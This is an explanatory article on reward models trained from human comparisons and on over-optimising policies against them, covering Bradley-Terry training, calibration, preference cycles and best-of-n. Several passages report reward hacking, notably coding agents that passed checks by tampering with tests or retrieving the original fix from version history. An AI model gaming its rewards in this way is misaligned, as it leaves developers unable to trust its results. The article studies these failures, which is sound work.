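# Reward models trained on human comparisons, and what happens when a policy is optimised against them

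## What an evaluator model is and why one is trained

An evaluator model, which most researchers call a reward model, is a neural network that reads a request and a reply and returns a single number estimating how good a person would find the reply. To train it, developers have people compare two or more replies to the same request and pick the best, and the network learns to predict their picks. Developers then adjust a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, so that the evaluator gives its replies high numbers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

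The evaluator only approximates human judgement. A language model optimised strongly enough against it can produce replies that score highly but are no better than its earlier ones, or are worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### Prompts, responses and policies

The text a user gives a language model is the prompt, and the text the model returns is the response. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any prompt, a language model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it might give. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Training a policy moves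 probability from some responses to others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person comparing the two preferred that answer. A policy might give either answer with some probability, and good training would make the preferred one more likely.

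A pretrained model has learned to continue text from the internet, not to answer questions. The first step in fixing this is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and training makes those answers more probable. The fine-tuned model is normally the starting point for later training. But good demonstrations are expensive, and imitating them has other drawbacks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

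### Why people compare, and why a network stands in for them

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every response the policy tries. In a game such as chess, the rules supply this score, but other tasks can be harder to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that computes the right score from the robot's sensor data, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote the formula wanted.

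Formulas for scoring text can also disagree with human judgment. Researchers have long scored automatic summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that when both summaries came from models trained on demonstrations, ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary human judges preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from policies trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Their evaluator models agreed with the judges on 62% of those harder pairs.

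People are asked to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because they struggle to make fine distinctions consistently when giving scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparing answers is also easier than demonstrating a good one, since someone can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either.

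People are too slow to score every response during training. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million scored responses. At a minute per response, one person would need almost seventeen years of full-time work to score enough for a single training run. They instead collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons and trained a network on them to do the scoring. The number of responses used in training has grown since. The recipe for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a reasoning model, calls for 128 responses to each training prompt.

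### The pipeline

Most later work follows the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They built InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models made from GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts gave them a starting model.

Next, a team of about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of honest disagreement.

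Ouyang and colleagues then built the evaluator from a fine-tuned language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and had the model output a single number instead. Training adjusts the network so that the response people preferred tends to get the higher number. The gap between two responses' numbers determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one to the other (the Bradley-Terry model). The evaluator had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, to save computing power and because training at the larger size could be unstable. The researchers also tested whether evaluators had just learned the quirks of particular labelers. Evaluators trained on comparisons from four-fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained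 on. Both figures are near the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

In the last stage, the policy responds to prompts, the evaluator scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, this stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. (A simpler alternative, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.) The developers can then repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new evaluator on them, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models.

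### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. On the robot tasks, robots trained on 700 of these choices, without access to the task's scoring formula, did nearly as well as robots trained on the formula. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

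In one side experiment, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and never updated the evaluator. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies of the same repeated moves. This happened because the evaluator had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same method to pretrained language models, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For continuing a passage of fiction in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model 86% of the time. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting policies were what the paper called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written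 references. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labelers apparently used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into getting reliable human judgments. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout, until labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only on demonstrations. They also deliberately over-trained some policies and found that human approval rose and then fell.

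Ouyang and colleagues extended the pipeline from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. After that result, the pipeline became standard.

### Proxy score, true score and distance moved

The proxy score is the number that the evaluator gives a response. The true score is the quality that the proxy score stands in for. Nobody can observe the true score directly, so researchers can only estimate it, either by asking more people or by building an artificial setting in which they know the answer.

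What counts as the true score is also partly a choice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their models to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. In the case of the smart copiers, the evaluator may have predicted the labelers' preferences quite well, but the labelers were rewarding something the researchers did not want. An evaluator can therefore go wrong either by misjudging what labelers prefer or by accurately predicting the preferences of labelers who are a poor guide.

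Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, traces the general problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen, because the problem is in the proxy itself.

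Studying this requires some way to say how far a policy has moved from its starting model, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For a prompt *x*, with π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) ln [ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses *y*. In words: take the responses that the policy now gives, ask how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithms. Because the logarithms are natural ones, the unit is the nat.

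Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. After optimisation, the policy gives A 90% of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. A policy that has not moved has a divergence of zero, and one that always gives A has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the starting model gave A only once in a thousand times, a policy that always gave A would have a divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. In the original example, giving B 90% of the time would also produce a divergence of 0.37 nats, so the divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the move was an improvement.

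Nobody can list every possible response to a real prompt, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the log ratio over those. Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all subtracted a multiple of this log ratio from the proxy score during training. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty, and it is partly meant to keep the policy producing responses that the evaluator can still judge.

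### Learned evaluators and rule-based checks in 2026

Some tasks don't need a model to predict human opinion, because a program can check whether the solution to an equation is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and much of the training in mathematics and code now uses this method.

Microsoft AI's model is a fairly clear example of this division. The company trained three specialist versions and then merged them. It scored the science and mathematics specialist by comparing final answers with known correct ones, using algebra software or an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade), and by running competition code against test cases. The software specialist had to make a real project's tests pass, and AI judges added marks for qualities that tests miss. The company describes an evaluator trained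 on human preferences only for the third specialist, which covered helpfulness and safety. It used this evaluator together with AI judges and simple checks, such as whether a response kept to a word limit. The merged model then had a last, light round of training that followed the third specialist's recipe, so the learned evaluator also helped shape the finished model.

Microsoft AI found the verifiable scores less prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns the score without doing the task. But coding agents still hacked them by looking up the original fix on the internet, recovering it from the project's version history, or tampering with the tests. Good checks are also laborious to build. Of 4.87 million candidate coding tasks from public GitHub projects, 265,617 survived verification. The learned evaluator was trained on human scores from 1 to 5, and in one audit it gave a 3 or better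 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. Microsoft AI therefore added a separate safety judge, and any response that fails it receives the minimum reward regardless of its other scores.

According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For all other tasks, it has dropped the conventional evaluator that outputs one number. Instead, the model being trained grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this produces robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, a blind spot in one role may well carry over to the other.

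Rule-based checks do not cover all of mathematics either. For mathematics and physics problems on which standard checkers fail, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) returns to a learned evaluator, this time a language model that reasons before it gives a score.

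## How the evaluator turns comparisons into a preference probability

A few tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to train an evaluator because it starts out as a language model. The network can already process text, so training only has to teach it which differences people care about.

### From text to a single number

The reward model takes as input the prompt followed by the finished response, split into tokens. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list using the tokens that came before. The last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, so developers usually use its hidden state from the final layer as a summary of the prompt and response.

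A linear head replaces the chatbot's output layer. It multiplies each entry in this hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Liu and colleagues write the score as r(*x*, *y*) = η · φ(*x*, *y*), where φ is the hidden state for prompt *x* and response *y*, and η is the list of weights. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head adds only 4,096 weights. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network too, so the hidden state comes to hold information that helps predict people's choices.

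*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes scoring a response as taking considerably less computation than generating one. A policy needs one pass through the network for every token it produces, while an evaluator processes a finished response in a single pass. Some evaluators also score each step of a chain of reasoning, but they can need several passes and are hard to train.

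### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

To turn two scores into a prediction, the evaluator uses only the difference between them:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(r(*a*) − r(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Chess ratings use the same idea, and a score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 rating points.

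*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard justification for the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that each response has a fixed quality, but a person judging it perceives that quality plus random noise, and picks whichever response seems better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of picking *a*. With Gaussian noise, the result is a very similar formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

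The score gap is also the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.73. A gap of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 0.88.

Training needs a measure of how wrong each prediction was. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the choice the person actually made:

L = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

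| Score gap in favour of one response | Predicted probability that a person prefers it | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Confident mistakes are expensive. Widening a gap from 2 to 4 saves 0.11 when the label agrees and costs 1.89 when it does not.

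The gradient of the loss tells the training algorithm which way to move each score, and how hard. If *p* is the probability that the evaluator gave to the person's choice, then

∂L/∂r(chosen) = −(1 − *p*) and ∂L/∂r(rejected) = 1 − *p*.

Gradient descent raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, each in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the labelled choice. If the model scores one response 1 point above the other and the label agrees, this factor is 0.27. If the label disagrees, the factor is 0.73 and the scores move in the opposite direction.

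Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose *a*. At a gap of 1, the 73 agreeing labels push the gap wider with a total force of 73 × 0.27, and the 27 disagreeing labels push it narrower with a total force of 27 × 0.73. These cancel, so the gap stays where it is. In general, training settles where the predicted probability of a choice equals the share of people who made it, so the model can learn a probability from individual choices alone.

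Most real pairs have only one label, though, so there is no opposing label to offset it. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a large network can memorise the labels and become far too sure of them. When InstructGPT's developers shuffled all their comparisons together, the evaluator overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same training step. This also saved computation, because nine ranked responses need only nine passes through the network to supply all 36 comparisons.

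With the rest of the network held fixed, fitting the head is logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. Liu and colleagues show that the information in a comparison grows with *p*(1 − *p*) and with the size of that difference. The first factor is 0.25 at even odds and only 0.02 at a probability of 0.98, so the evaluator learns very little from a comparison whose result is nearly certain.

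The comparisons also have to cover the differences that will matter later. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear heads on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following prompts. The head trained on similar prompts was 82% accurate. Two heads trained on safety-focused comparisons were 74% and 75% accurate, although their score gaps were almost as wide.

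### What the score does not mean

An evaluator's scores can only be meaningfully compared between responses to the same prompt. If it gives a recipe 5.2 and a proof 1.3, the recipe is not necessarily the better piece of work. Adding a constant *c* to the scores of all the responses to one prompt changes no prediction, because (r(*a*) + *c*) − (r(*b*) + *c*) = r(*a*) − r(*b*). People compare responses to the same prompt, so the data does not determine this constant, which can be different for each prompt. The general level of a trained evaluator's scores for each prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise.

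For the same reason, a high score does not mean that a response is good. Two dreadful responses can be three points apart.

Developers handle the arbitrary constant in several ways. InstructGPT's developers shifted their evaluator's scores so that the answers written by labelers averaged zero. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's evaluators for gender bias by measuring how much the score changed when one gendered word was swapped for another, since the raw scores meant nothing by themselves. The constant causes more trouble when several evaluators score the same response. If one evaluator's scores are all ten points higher than the others', the spread looks like a serious disagreement even when all of them rank every pair identically. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating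 how uncertain an evaluator is, therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls each pair's scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

The scale of the scores, unlike their level, affects the predicted probability. Doubling every score would turn a prediction of 0.73 into 0.88, and comparing the predictions with the labels would show whether 0.88 was too confident.

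### Calibration

An evaluator is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose the response it favours. Among pairs where it predicts 0.8, people should choose that response about 80% of the time. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual rate, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. If the average prediction in a bin is 0.8 but people chose the favoured response only 70% of the time, that bin's error is 0.1.

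An evaluator can have low calibration error without being accurate. If each pair were equally likely to appear in either order, an evaluator that always output 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero but would be useless for predicting which response people prefer.

Bai and colleagues found that evaluators trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. RewardUQ reports calibration errors below 0.1 for evaluators built on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model. *WildReward* (2026), which trained evaluators on ordinary users' conversations with chatbots, reports an error below 0.03. That figure makes the evaluators look slightly better calibrated than they are, because the researchers fitted a formula for converting score gaps into probabilities on half of the test data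 before measuring the error on the other half.

All these figures are averages over a particular set of responses. Bai and colleagues said they trusted the probabilities only for responses like those in the training data, and within the range of scores they had checked. When they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a cut-off, accuracy fell as the cut-off rose. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. An optimised policy produces high-scoring responses, so it relies on the evaluator in the range where the evaluator is least accurate.

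The researchers also found a few comparisons that the evaluator got wrong with high confidence. In the worst one, one reply was an honest admission of not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The evaluator scored the explanation much higher. The researchers had written both replies by hand, but the evaluator was trained only on text written by models, which may explain why it failed so badly.

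Calibration is harder to test when people disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that expected calibration error has no sound definition then, because there is no single correct label to compare with. A reasonable target for an evaluator's predicted probability is the share of people who would choose each response. But checking this for a given pair requires many labels, and most datasets have only one label per pair.

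### Disagreement and cycles

A pair of responses gets a score gap of zero if people are evenly split between them, as they might be over a political question, or if nobody can tell them apart because they differ only by a comma. According to Fang and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

When several people label a pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 split is recorded as a clear win. Training then keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards, whereas training on the actual votes would hold it at about 0.4, or ln(3/2). Using the fraction of votes as the label corrects the probability, but it doesn't distinguish careless mistakes by the minority from different preferences. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets with repeated human labels and found that people's judgments often formed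 clusters or opposite camps, which suggests that much of the disagreement is more than noise.

More comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily reveal the camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, reports a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a population. Identifying it requires people to rank three or more responses. Liu and colleagues raise a prior question that statistics can't settle: whether an evaluator should estimate the preference of the average person, one group or one user.

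Disagreement between people can also produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a single score would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when in fact 67% of people prefer the more popular response in each pair.

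The paper proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. How often cycles occur is less clear. About 6% of randomly drawn mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses were cyclic. In the paper's model, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

That second result is less damaging than it sounds. The model assumes that the difference in appeal between any two responses never exceeds a fixed limit, however many responses there are. A cycle among mediocre responses also does little harm if another response beats them all. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which a majority prefers a fourth response to each of the three in the cycle. Direct measurements of cycles are scarce, and some are of language models rather than people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset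 of judgments about long answers, tested language models as judges and found cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

The Bradley-Terry formula can fail to fit people's preferences even when those preferences contain no cycle. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, the formula predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If people actually choose A over C only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three rates. With equal amounts of data on each pair, training would compromise on about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that an exact fit exists only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. When they don't, the best fit can even reverse the order of two responses.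 Preferences that meet this condition can still produce a poor evaluator, for example if people consistently favour familiar formatting.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, training finds the closest one, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In their test on artificial data with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry formula and 6.6 when they did not. More comparisons would shrink the first error further, but part of the second would remain. They also say that the formula suits data in which the preferred and rejected responses were produced independently, but may suit data poorly when someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

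### Evaluators that read both responses

One remedy is to put the prompt and both responses into the network together and have it output the probability that the first is better. Such a model doesn't rely on a separate score for each response, so it can represent a cycle, and it can compare details directly. But it has no built-in guarantee that swapping the two responses will swap the probabilities, and the number of passes grows quickly if every pair is compared. For the 128 responses per prompt in Microsoft AI's recipe, an ordinary evaluator needs 128 passes, while comparing every pair would take 128 × 127 / 2, or 8,128.

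*RRC* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each response with a small fixed set of reference responses. With eight references, the 128 responses need 1,024 comparisons, but the resulting ranking depends partly on which references the developers choose.

Another approach still processes each response once, but outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) combines two responses' vectors in a formula that gives the log odds that one is preferred to the other. The simplest version places each response at a point on a circle, and a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn behind it. Three responses spaced evenly round the circle form a cycle, in which each beats the one behind it. The paper proves that the method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences if the vectors have enough entries.

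*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for any fixed vector length, there are some cycles for which the model cannot represent a further response that beats everything in the cycle. The paper's model therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector, so that the score can represent the overall ranking and the vector can represent only the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a test of evaluators, this improved results by a modest 1.23% with a small Gemma model. When preferences can be cyclic, there may be no best response for a policy to aim at, so researchers who use these evaluators usually train the policy as a player in a game against another policy.

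### Evaluators that output a distribution

Other designs keep one response as input but output a range of possible scores. The version that Fang and colleagues study has two linear heads, one for the average score *r* and one for its spread *s* across people. The predicted probability is then

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = Φ((r(*a*) − r(*b*)) / √(s(*a*)² + s(*b*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A controversial response can now have a high average and a wide spread. However, comparisons alone can't pin these numbers down. Multiply every average and every spread by ten, and the tens cancel.

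Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. The low bar sits at 0 and the high bar at 1. If 84% of people think a response clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.5. With 98% and 2%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is only about 0.25. On four datasets where labelers disagreed, their evaluators did better than the alternatives, and so did policies trained with those evaluators. However, existing datasets rarely include the extra labels, so these came from other evaluators and language models, and the measured spread may partly reflect those models as well as people.

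An average and a spread still describe a distribution with one peak, which represents two opposing groups poorly. The evaluator in *Diffusion Reward Models* can output a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often on examples where people were more divided. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of evaluators and measures what share of them prefers each response. If individual evaluators could reproduce individual people's choices exactly, a set of 25 could match the population's split with a typical error of at most ten percentage points. But every response would then need 25 scores, and someone would still have to decide how to combine them before training a policy.

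### Evaluators that write a critique first

The newest common design, the generative evaluator, keeps the language model's output layer. It usually takes the prompt and both responses, then writes a critique followed by a verdict, A or B. The main attraction, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), is that by writing the critique, the model can work out which qualities matter for the particular prompt, such as a program's logic rather than its comments. The written grading that DeepSeek adopted in place of single scores, described earlier, is also a form of generative evaluation.

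In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of reasoning by training one 8-billion-parameter model to judge in two ways. It averaged 77.6% accuracy on three benchmarks when it read both responses and gave an immediate verdict, and 84.2% when it reasoned first. A conventional evaluator built on the same base model averaged 83.2%, but it was trained on about 20 million annotations, while the model that Wu and colleagues trained used only 20,000 examples. Training on a very large number of comparisons seems to provide much of the improvement that reasoning does. Wu and colleagues also found that conventional evaluators tended to do better on easy cases and generative ones on hard cases.

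The reasoning takes hundreds of tokens per judgment, whereas a conventional evaluator needs one pass. Wu and colleagues therefore had their model reason only when its immediate verdict was uncertain. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, and the number of tokens fell by 22.5%. On the hardest benchmark, it fell by only 6.2% because almost all of the immediate verdicts were uncertain.

A critique can also look more trustworthy than it is. Training typically rewards the model for reaching the right verdict, and with two options a bad argument will do so half the time. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a language model to split each generated critique into separate claims, which are matched against critiques written by people. A bare verdict also lacks the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula provided. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) restores it by having the model write down the probability that people would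 prefer B. The training reward is highest on average when this number matches the share of people who prefer B, so if 70% do, the model does best by writing 0.7. One version of the reward penalises confident mistakes especially heavily.

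## How a policy is optimised against the score

A developer can use a trained reward model to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled responses (best-of-n), or to train the policy further with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, all three methods lead to much the same distribution over responses, but in practice the distributions often differ.

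### Best-of-n

Best-of-n samples n responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve responses without retraining. They also warn that a large n makes it more likely that the returned response ranked first because of a rare, extreme error in its score.

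Filtering amounts to sampling from a new policy, so it has a KL divergence from the starting model like any other. Rank all the starting model's possible responses by score, and let *u* be the share of them that a given response beats. If no single response is very likely, best-of-n makes a response at rank *u* about n*u*^(n−1) times as probable as before. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely and the median one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the responses best-of-n returns gives

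KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The evaluator will prefer the best of n responses to a single fresh sample with probability at most n/(n + 1). The fresh sample is the evaluator's favourite of all n + 1 responses with probability 1/(n + 1), and in that case it beats whichever response best-of-n selected.

| n | Divergence from the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate, as judged by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
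| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last row is the largest n that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move far from the starting model. It also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under that model. If the starting model gives a response once in a billion tries, best-of-1,000 will return it at most once in a million.

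Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-16 returns the worse response only if all sixteen samples are that response, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. The true divergence is therefore just under ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The gap keeps widening as n grows, because the formula's value rises without limit and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

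The formula becomes exact as the probability of every response approaches zero, so that the same response never turns up twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Long, open-ended responses are usually improbable enough for the formula to be accurate, but short factual ones are not. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was far off at an n of about 20. Any error in published curves that rely on the formula makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

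The main practical objection to best-of-n sampling is that the model has to generate n responses to every request. One way to avoid this is to fine-tune the model on its own best-of-n responses, as Meta did with Llama 2, so that a single sample is more like the best of n.

### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning needs a statement of what the training should maximise. For a prompt *x*, the usual one is

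average of r(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over responses *y* from the policy. The number β sets the price of moving. At β = 0.1, one more nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the average proxy score by more than 0.1. Some researchers set a budget instead. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, maximises the proxy score subject to a cap on the divergence. This comes to the same thing, since each cap corresponds to some value of β.

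Unusually for a training objective, this one has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Leaving out *x* to save space, write the objective as one sum:

Σ π(*y*) [ r(*y*) − β ln( π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) ) ].

Since r(*y*) equals β ln exp(r(*y*)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(*y*) ln[ π(*y*) / ( π₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) ) ].

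The expression π₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Call its total Z and divide by it, which gives

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z.

The objective is now β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by the exponential of that response's score divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

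In the earlier example of a prompt with two equally likely responses, suppose the evaluator scores A one point above B. The optimal policy gives A 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and 99.995% at β = 0.1. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these percentages unchanged because the extra factor cancels in the rescaling, so the arbitrary constant in an evaluator's scores does not affect the optimal policy.

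The exponential also magnifies errors in the score. If the evaluator overrates one response by one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that response about 22,000 times too much weight relative to the others. With such an error, a response that the starting model would almost never produce can dominate π\*, which is optimal only for the proxy score.

Nobody can compute π\* for a real prompt, because Z is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approach π\* in small steps.

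### One update step

A step begins with a prompt and a group of responses sampled from the current policy. Suppose there are four, and the evaluator scores them 3.1, 2.4, 2.0 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean, 2.0, from each score gives that response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than the policy's usual response to this prompt: +1.1, +0.4, 0 and −1.5.

For each response, the software then computes the direction of weight change that would raise the response's log-probability fastest. It multiplies each direction by the response's advantage, adds up the results, and moves the weights a small step along the total. In symbols, the policy gradient is the average of A(*y*) ∇ ln π(*y*|*x*). Responses with positive advantages tend to become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Individual responses can be exceptions because all responses share the same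 weights, so making one more likely also makes similar ones more likely.

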